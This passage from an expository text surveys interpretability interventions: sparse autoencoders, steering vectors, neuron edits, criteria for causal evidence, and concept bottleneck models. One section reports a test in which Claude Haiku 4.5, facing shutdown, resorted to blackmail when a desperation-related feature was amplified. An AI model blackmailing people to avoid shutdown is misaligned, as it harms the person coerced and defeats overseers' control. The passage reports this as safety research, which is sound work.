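To use the formulas, an engineer needs a direction d. Sparse autoencoders supply thousands of directions without anyone listing the concepts beforehand. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the two halves of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder turns a state x into feature values, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers and σ sets small values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the state from these values as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

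Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state, and the second is a penalty of λ for every active feature, so training balances accuracy against the number of features used.

A sparse autoencoder might break the state (2, 1) into 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.25 × (1, 0), with a third feature, whose direction is (0, 1), inactive. The first feature's value is 1.25 rather than 2 because its direction overlaps with the second's. Subtracting the first feature's term leaves (1.25, 0), a lead of 1.25 instead of the earlier 1.4. The meaning of "removing the concept" therefore depends on which other concepts the autoencoder has learned. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this subtraction to ablate a set of features at once, with the formula h − Σ fᵢdᵢ.

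The features come without names, so someone has to find the right one. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 131,072 features of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represented a given concept. For the concept "Portuguese", an agent could compare texts in Portuguese with English texts about Portuguese and with unrelated texts, and look for a feature that responded only to the first group. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for telling such texts apart, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. When the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8, which suggests that a feature that recognises a concept may do little to produce it.

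How the autoencoder is trained also affects how useful its features are. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) steered a small language model with randomly sampled features, and the text moved towards the expected concept in only 6.3% of trials. When they added a penalty on large weights to the autoencoder's training, this rose to 13.0%.

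If the engineer knows which concept she wants to change, she can calculate a direction from contrasting inputs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several methods. Activation Addition runs the network on one pair of contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other and adds the difference at a single token. Another method averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every token. If the average state is (3.2, 2.6) for photographs of women and (2, 1) for otherwise similar photographs of men, the difference is (1.2, 1.6). Dividing this by its length, 2, gives the direction in the example, (0.6, 0.8).

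*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) derives a direction for altruism in the language model Qwen 2.5-7B from pairs of answers to the same questions, one meant to be altruistic and one not. The researchers had another model rate the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, then averaged the differences in activations. This filter matters because the average includes everything that consistently distinguishes the two sets. If the altruistic answers were also longer, the direction would partly represent length.

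An engineer can also change individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To estimate how much the answer depends on each neuron without a separate run for each one, they multiplied the neuron's activation by a gradient. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

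They then rescaled each group. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The "state" group was the only one that did not change the top answer. Arora and colleagues also multiplied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 (m = −1) to 2 (m = 1). Changing this neuron alone was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. Researchers dispute whether neurons or learned features make better units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further work that traces behaviours to small groups of neurons.

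### Changing the answer to a sum

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a network's state that stands for a symbol in a particular position, such as 3 as the second number. A direction for "3" alone would not be enough to edit a sum, because order matters: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols. They used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and sums of the form a + b × c or a × b + c with whole numbers from −9 to 9.

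McCoy and colleagues hypothesized that the model's states follow the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is a list of numbers for a symbol and rᵢ is a list for its position. The product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, producing a table for that symbol in that position. The formula adds these tables, and W and b convert the result into a list as long as the model's state. The researchers adjusted the numbers in fᵢ, rᵢ, W and b until the formula matched the model's real states as closely as possible. When they replaced the model's states for the sum with those from the formula, its accuracy differed by only 2.36 percentage points on average.

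Because the formula is a sum, McCoy and colleagues could take out one part and put in another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. They subtracted the part for 3 in its position and added the part for 8 in the same position. The prompt still contained a 3, but the model now answered −34, which is correct for −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type produced the intended answer 97.8% of the time. The average over 31 types of edit, in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, was 90.3%.

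An exact new answer is stronger evidence than a change of tone or topic, since a model that the edit had only disrupted would be unlikely to produce −34. But the edit was extensive. According to the analysis, every token from the 3 onwards carries some information about the 3, so the researchers changed the states of all these tokens at all 25 layers they had analysed. Such edits worked almost as well when they changed only the states of the number's own token. A sceptic could say that replacing 3 with 8 at every layer is not very different from typing an 8.

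This objection is weaker against edits that move a symbol. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" to the economists without changing the text, and moving an adjective this way worked in 98.0% of cases. Edits that moved a symbol did much worse when the researchers altered only the states of the symbol's own token, which suggests that information about structure is spread across several tokens.

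The method needs inputs with a known form because researchers have to list the possible positions in advance. They can do this for short sums and simple sentences, but it would be far harder for ordinary prose. The method also takes a lot of computing time, with the experiments on this one model using more than 3,000 GPU hours.

### Writing the change into the weights

Some of these edits can be reproduced exactly by changing the weights. If a single layer produces the state, adding 3d on every run is the same as adding 3d once to that layer's stored constants. Ablating d on every run is the same as multiplying the layer's output by the matrix I − ddᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves a state unchanged. For d = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of this matrix are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), as before. The engineer can multiply the matrix into the layer's weights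 once and save the result. In language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so she would have to do this for every earlier part of the network that contributes to the state. Patching can't be reproduced this way, because the inserted value comes from a different input each time.

An engineer can fine-tune a network using only examples of the outputs she wants, without a direction, which helps if nobody knows where in the network a behaviour arises. But she doesn't choose the internal change, so she has no single component to switch off if something else goes wrong. Steering is easier to undo because software can turn it on or off at run time, as Morise notes.

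Steering can also be combined with changes to the weights. *VSPO* (2026) describes a training method that steers a model to produce more varied answers, then uses this variation to shape the model's behaviour, so that the change is kept in the weights. An engineer could also try out a change by steering first, comparing the model's answers with and without the edit on a large set of prompts before deciding whether to change any weights.

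### Open tools

PyTorch hooks are enough for a model that fits on the engineer's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a model with 530 billion parameters needs 1 terabyte of memory. At the same precision, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size that Moonshot AI lists for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need more than 5 terabytes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes her edit with NNsight and adds one setting to run it remotely. The service inserts the edit into the model's computation and returns the values she asked to save. Several people can run different experiments on the same loaded model at once.

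Without such a service, many researchers settle for weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. They found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open-weight models were available.

Gemma Scope 2 provides trained sparse autoencoders, so researchers don't have to train their own. It covers every layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each autoencoder has between about 16,000 and 1 million features. Google's download page, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives the few lines of code needed to load an autoencoder with SAELens, an open library. People who don't program can explore the collection on the website Neuronpedia, through Google DeepMind's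 *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The site has one page for steering models and one for tracing how features influence each other.

Some tools are built for one type of model. *reward-lens* (2026) introduces a library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. People train reward models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so a researcher who wants to patch activations already has two contrasting inputs.

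All these tools depend on access to the weights, either directly or through a service like NDIF that holds them. An engineer can therefore use NDIF to steer a 405-billion-parameter Llama model from a laptop, but she cannot attach a hook to a closed model unless its owner provides a way.

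## When a change to the internals counts as evidence

If an engineer sets component 3177 to zero and CLIP's label changes from "nurse" to "doctor", she knows that her edit changed the label. She would like to know whether the model had called the doctor a nurse because she is a woman. The experiment supports that conclusion only under four conditions:

- The component represents women, and not something that often accompanies them in photographs, such as long hair.
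- The edit changes how the network represents the person's gender and nothing else that affects the label.
- The network could plausibly have reached the edited state by itself. Otherwise the new label may only reflect how it handles numbers it never normally computes.
- The edit has a similar effect on other photographs.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use edits of this kind to test explanations of language models. If someone explains a feature as "references to Paris", strengthening it should make the model mention Paris more often. The intervention success rate measures how often this works. They also measure coherence, meaning whether the text is still grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt, because a model that mentions Paris in every sentence is of little use. One edit towards religion, for example, produced the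 incoherent question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?"

### Labels

Like component 3177, most features get their names from the inputs that activate them most. These names show when a feature is active but not necessarily what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly favour green-related words in the output. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features about colour codes, and when the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The name "green" fit both features but was too coarse to predict what either would do.

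The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored each ranking from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last). Random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the examples that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457. When it also saw the words each feature favoured and the later features it connected to, the score improved to 0.355. These groups were difficult by design, so labels probably do better on average. But an engineer choosing between several plausible features faces this kind of group.

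A label can also describe a feature well near its normal values but fail further from them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the feature only produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept that figure high, but at the highest strength the figure was zero. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent by every measure the researchers used.

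Bhalla and colleagues found the same gap between detecting a topic and causing a model to write about it when they tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. Every probe detected its topic with 100% accuracy, but the probes' directions were often poor at steering the model towards it. They suspect that the probes had learned incidental patterns in the training sentences. They attribute the weak results of sparse autoencoders to noisy labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans.

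In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many of CLIP's features have a specific effect on the output. They set one feature to a high value across the whole image and recorded how the probabilities of about 5,000 words changed. A feature's score is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto n words scores n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so a more specific effect gets a higher score. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which in this idealised case means fewer than ten words. In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved all the probability onto a single word. In CLIP's deeper layers, usually 10–15% of features were steerable.

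The other 85–90% of features do not necessarily have wrong labels. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may have no effect on the output, may work only together with other features, or may stand for something that none of the 5,000 words describes. A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible label either, since a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. The test also strengthens features, whereas many corrections suppress them. For example, CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across the photograph. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features that respond to written words, which defended CLIP against such tricks better than earlier methods did.

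### Side effects

Edits have side effects partly because the directions for different concepts overlap. In the earlier invented example, the photograph's state was (2, 1) and the direction for "woman" was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the direction for "white coat" is (1, 0). Ablating "woman" changes the state to (0.8, −0.6), which reduces its "white coat" component from 2 to 0.8. The engineer has removed more than half of that component along with the "woman" component, and she can't tell from the new label which removal changed it.

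A sparse autoencoder can add its own side effect because it rebuilds the network's state imperfectly. If the engineer passes the rebuilt state to the next layer, she loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Bhalla and colleagues found this error significant even before they edited anything. *Steering LLMs?* avoids it by calculating the difference between the original and rebuilt states and adding it back after the edit.

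Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. He took 300 features from each of four language models, added each feature's direction to the state at the last token of many different texts, and measured two things:

- Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the output for one text and the average change over all texts, ignoring the sign. It is 1 if the edit always pushes the output along the same line and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.
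- Collateral is the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output.

Duan based his predictions on statistics he could compute without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how directly it affects the output words. The rank correlation between predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship.

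He then ranked features he had not used to fit the predictions, and steered with the best and worst of them on new texts. The table gives results for the main set of statistics in each model. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / predicted messy | Collateral: predicted clean / predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
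| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

In Llama, choosing features this way reduced collateral by about a quarter. That helps in deciding which of several candidates to try, but it's far from a guarantee that one of them is safe. Even Llama's "clean" features had a stability of only 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees between a typical change and the average one, so the same edit had rather different effects on different texts.

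The method also requires steering some features first, because Duan fitted his predictions to features whose side effects he had already measured. An engineer with a new model would have to do the same, since the most informative statistic differed between models. Duan used groups of only 25 to 32 features for the final comparison, and mostly used one steering strength. He counted disturbed features rather than failed tasks, so his side-effect figures don't measure how much a user would notice.

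### States the network does not normally reach

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured how far strong steering moves a network from its usual state. At the highest strength they used for Qwen, the edited state was about one and a half times as long as the original and pointed about 50 degrees away from it. A change in behaviour at that strength may mean only that the network has stopped working properly. Bhalla and colleagues found that every steering method they tried led to repetition at high strengths, including one continuation of a sentence about a favourite song that was almost entirely the word "yoga".

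Breakdown can also be less obvious. Common automatic checks look for loops and unusual lengths. In some of the settings that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined, these checks flagged no degenerate text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A researcher relying on these checks might conclude that suppressing a feature had removed a behaviour when it had degraded everything the model wrote.

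Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their edited states may not resemble states the model normally computes. They think such edits can still be principled, because each layer adds its output to a running total and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that total. This defence is reasonable for small edits but much weaker for edits as large as the state itself.

Suppressing a sparse feature is usually safer in this respect than strengthening it. Only a few features are active for any one input, so zero is a normal value for most of them. An engineer who changes component 3177 from 3.3 to zero gives it a value it already has for many photographs. Joseph and colleagues raised CLIP features to 150 to find their maximum effect, because higher values made no further difference. But even zero can be unusual in combination with the rest of the state. The "woman" component may never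 naturally be zero for a photograph in which the face and clothes suggest a woman. Activation patching has the same weakness, because the inserted value may never occur naturally with the other activations in that run.

### Results beyond one case

A result can satisfy the other conditions and still be a coincidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. If an engineer tests 10,000 features that do nothing, and each has a 1% chance of appearing to work, about 100 will appear to work.

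According to Méloux and colleagues, several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. One such test is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the engineer finds a convincing "woman" component there too, her method is finding patterns that training didn't create.

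It also helps to measure an effect on different cases from those used to find it. In *Steering LLMs?*, the researchers chose a steering strength for each feature using some instructions and reported the result on others. They also developed their method on one layer of the model and seven internet forums, then tested it on another layer and four other forums.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

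*AxBench* (2025) introduced a test in which a language model must follow an instruction and include a given concept in its answer. *Steering LLMs?* describes how a second model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero for any of them makes the overall score zero. Steering by a badly chosen feature or at the wrong strength scores poorly because it either leaves out the concept or spoils the text.

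*AxBench* found that even simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with an autoencoder, and better than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar result with four models, ten topics such as chess and snow, and 210 open-ended prompts. Their best internal methods were two "lenses", which translate a network's state into the words it would produce. These introduced the topic in about 50% and 60% of cases while keeping the text close to its normal coherence, but prompting still gave a better balance of success and coherence.

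Later work got better results from autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* suggested that poor labels had held them back. It labelled features by comparing their activity with people's tags on forum posts, so a feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active in posts about baseball and rarely in others. It kept only features that also showed some sign of influencing the output, and it tuned the strength of each one separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. The method offers little help to someone who needs a concept for which no good feature exists.

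Individual neurons are another option. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered open-weight models about as well as methods that require training, and also helped to find hidden behaviours.

*Steering LLMs?* objects that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to a user who wants a poem about baseball, and she should ask for one. But a prompt can't replace an intervention as a test of an explanation. Asking CLIP or a language model to ignore gender doesn't reveal which component had been responding to it. *AxBench* therefore weakens the case for steering more as an everyday control than as a diagnostic tool. Still, if steering with a feature fails to produce its supposed concept, people should doubt the feature's label.

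Even a successful edit is ambiguous evidence, because it may produce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which different methods moved the network's state to introduce the same topic. Autoencoders and lenses moved it in almost perpendicular directions, even when both succeeded.

### Are neurons readable?

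Researchers began to train autoencoders because single neurons seemed too confusing to use. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argued that the field had misread the evidence. In his account, networks rarely pack unrelated concepts into one neuron; instead, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

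Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He warns that the figures depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

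Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the experts' neuron activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

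Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. The predicted values undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This test is better evidence for the descriptions because it checks whether they capture what the rest of the network uses the neuron for.

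Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, answers three older objections to neurons:

- *A neuron responds to unrelated inputs.* In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
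- *Representations change from layer to layer.* They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- *Facts are spread over many neurons.* They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

Their first answer depends on the words "at once", because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without counting towards the 1%. Readable neurons also don't show whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates two ideas that people often conflate. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, while superposition means that a network stores concepts in overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. For example,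 two neurons can store one concept as (0.6, 0.8) and another as (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the directions are exactly perpendicular and don't interfere. The direction for a third concept would have to overlap with at least one of the first two.

The replies to Goodfire concern how far its results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token because the largest model has many more of them. inneratom-ai also applied Goodfire's rule to the model Goodfire used, and included a sub-network that processes every token, which Tigges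 and colleagues had left untouched. They report a share of about 18%.

They also suspect that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives tokens that the model has already sorted, so its neurons get less varied input. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where they expect the sorting to depend less on the token. They credit researchers at Transluce with showing that small sets of neurons can explain a model's computation faithfully. They also planned a separate test of the 90% figure.

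In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that this research was originally meant to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate problems in future models. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text might not fit in the unfamiliar situations where such behaviour appears. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear description, nobody could read them all to find out why a model produced one word.

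Evidence from image models is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than neurons did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that older architectures produce messy neurons. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found similar proportions of steerable units among neurons and features. But when they sampled a quarter of each, the neurons gave access to only about 50 of the 5,000 words and the features to about 550. This is partly because an autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons.

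The dispute matters less for a single intervention than for an explanation of the whole model. An engineer who suppresses one neuron avoids the autoencoder's errors and doesn't have to train a second network. She still needs to show that the neuron behaves as described. As the "John" neuron illustrates, she should check what the neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

### From the edited model to the deployed one

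Users interact with the edited model only if its developer keeps the edit. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. When the researchers strengthened one feature related to desperation, the model resorted to blackmail. Strengthening other features with similar labels did not have this effect.

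This shows that the model can produce blackmail and that this feature can trigger it. It doesn't show how often, if ever, the unedited model would do so. To learn that, the researchers would need to know whether the feature gets similarly strong in normal use and the model behaves badly when it does. If they found such cases, suppressing the feature there would be a stronger test than adding it elsewhere, because the behaviour would have arisen without their intervention.

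A random edit of the same size helps separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any large disturbance. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their three interchangeable features together in Qwen, 7 of 72 answers, or about 10%, contained placeholder text. With random directions that distorted the state equally, 6 of 2,400 answers did, or 0.25%. But the random edits also reduced the variety of the model's words by a third. Because random edits can do damage of their own, researchers should compare the kind of damage as well as the amount.

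Testing a change at several strengths shows whether its effect grows steadily. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen singled out three features in Qwen, and only one had an effect that did. The disclaimer feature switched to producing a different behaviour. The third seemed to switch too, but it had only made the model break down. The three could have looked alike if tested at a single strength.

The following invented figures show how these checks might work in the CLIP case. The engineer collects 100 new photographs of female doctors and 100 of female nurses, none of which she used to find the component.

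| | No edit | "Woman" halved | "Woman" set to zero | Random edit, same size as setting to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors labelled "nurse" | 40 | 24 | 12 | 38 |
| Nurses labelled "doctor" | 5 | 9 | 21 | 6 |

The random edit changes little, and the real edit's effect grows steadily with its strength, so the component probably pushes the model towards "nurse". Setting the component to zero corrects 28 labels but introduces 16 new errors. If the classifier sees three female nurses for every female doctor, total errors per 400 photographs rise from 40 + 3 × 5 = 55 to 12 + 3 × 21 = 75. Halving the component gives 24 + 3 × 9 = 51. The engineer has good evidence about the cause of the bias, but the edit that showed it most clearly would make the classifier less accurate with this mix of photographs.

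## Systems designed so that people can look inside and intervene

The engineer who suppressed component 3177 in CLIP first had to find it and then test whether its name was accurate. Designers can reduce this work by deciding before training which parts of a network people will read and change, and what those parts will represent. Control engineers and chip makers have built this kind of access into their products for decades.

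### Tanks and chips

Control theory describes a system by its state, the internal quantities that determine what it does next. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman introduced two properties of such systems. A system is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to work out its state, and controllable if its inputs can bring it from any state to any other.

Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower one. Each hour half the water leaves each tank, and half of what leaves the upper tank reaches the lower one. Only the lower tank has a gauge, which reads 8 litres now and 7 litres an hour later. Of those 7 litres, 4 were already there, so 3 came from above. Those 3 litres are a quarter of what the upper tank held, so it held 12 litres. The system is observable although the upper tank has no gauge. If a pump can add or remove water at the upper tank, the operator can also set both levels within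 two hours, at least in the mathematical model. Without the connecting pipe, she could not work out the upper tank's level from the gauge or use the pump to change the lower tank's level.

An engineer can check from the plans whether a system is controllable and observable. If the system's state x consists of n quantities, u is the input and y is the output, the equations are x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t and y_t = Cx_t. The system is controllable when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

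Chips have far more internal storage cells than pins, which makes them hard to test from outside. Take a 64-bit counter that adds 1 at every tick of the chip's clock. A tester who can only let it run from zero has to wait 2⁶³ ticks for the top bit to change, or about 292 years at a billion ticks per second. Chip makers therefore add a small switch to each cell, and in test mode these switches link the cells into a "scan chain". The tester pushes in 64 bits, one per tick, runs the counter normally for one tick, and pushes the resulting 64 bits out, which takes 129 ticks in total.

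This practice is called design for testability. The switches take up space on every chip sold and slow its signals slightly. They can also help attackers. Researchers have used scan chains to extract encryption keys, so manufacturers often lock the chains after testing. Manufacturers accept these drawbacks because a faulty chip is much cheaper to discard at the factory than to find inside a finished product.

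### What a learned network lacks

A neural network needs no extra circuitry of this kind, because an engineer with white-box access can already read and overwrite every activation. But nobody specified what a given neuron should compute for, say, a photograph of a doctor, so the engineer can't check activations for faults the way a chip's tester checks bits. The tester knows from the design which bits should come out for any pattern she puts in, so a single wrong bit proves a fault.

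Studying the connections does not fill this gap. In a circuit diagram, a wire between two parts means that a designer wanted one to affect the other. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a large weight may have no such purpose. Many features share a narrow channel between layers, so training can leave strong connections between unrelated features. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each one linked were never active together.

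Building access into a network therefore means arranging its training so that certain parts acquire a known meaning and the output depends on them.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of named concepts between its input and its predicted label. Its first part, h, predicts the concepts from the input, ĉ = h(x). Its second part, g, predicts the label from the concepts alone, ŷ = g(ĉ). Developers train the model on examples that include the correct label and the correct value of each concept. A user who disagrees with a predicted concept value can replace ĉ with her own values c′, and the model then returns g(c′) for that case only.

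A hypothetical model that labels photographs of hospital staff might calculate its score for "doctor" minus its score for "nurse" as 3 × white coat − 2 × scrubs + 1 × stethoscope − 1. In one photograph, a folder hides most of the coat, and the model predicts 0.2 for the coat, 0.6 for scrubs and 0.9 for the stethoscope. The difference is 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.7, so the label is "nurse". The user sees a white collar above the folder and sets the coat value to 1, which raises the difference to 1.7 and changes the label to "doctor".

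A user could instead change the model's label directly, but *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is harder when the user doesn't know how the concepts and labels are related. A doctor, for example, may be certain of what she sees in an X-ray but less certain of what it implies in combination with everything else.

Researchers had used such attributes in image recognition since at least 2009. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the models their current form in 2020 and tested them on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying bird species. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became considerably more accurate when the researchers corrected the models' predictions of concepts such as "bone spurs" or "wing colour". The corrections came from the dataset labels, which stood in for an expert.

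Concept labels require expert knowledge and labour, which *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) identifies as an obstacle to wider use of these models. Some developers have language models supply the labels instead, which saves labour but introduces errors that the training has to allow for.

### Measuring and improving the response to corrections

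Laguna and colleagues turned the benefit of corrections into a number, which they call intervenability:

E[L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

Here y is the right label, ŷ the model's prediction, ŷ′ its prediction after a correction, and L the loss, a measure of error. E is the average over many cases and corrections. In the hospital example, the usual conversion turns a lead of −0.7 into a 33% probability for "doctor", with a loss of 1.10. After the correction, a lead of 1.7 gives 85% and a loss of 0.17, so the gain is about 0.9. If a correction to a second photograph raised the loss from 0.2 to 0.5, the average gain would be about 0.3.

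This measure is much narrower than Herrmann's intervenability, since it covers only corrections to concepts and their effect on accuracy. It also depends on how often the model is wrong. A correction can't remove more than the original loss, so a model that is almost always right scores close to zero however well it responds to corrections.

Laguna and colleagues also found a way to correct concepts in an ordinary network that has no concept layer:

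1. They choose a layer and train a probe q to predict the concepts from the network's state z at that layer. This takes only a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, they search for a new state z′ that minimises λL(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term is large if the probe still disagrees with the user, and the second if the new state is far from the old one. The number λ sets the balance.
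3. They pass z′ to the remaining layers, which compute a new label.

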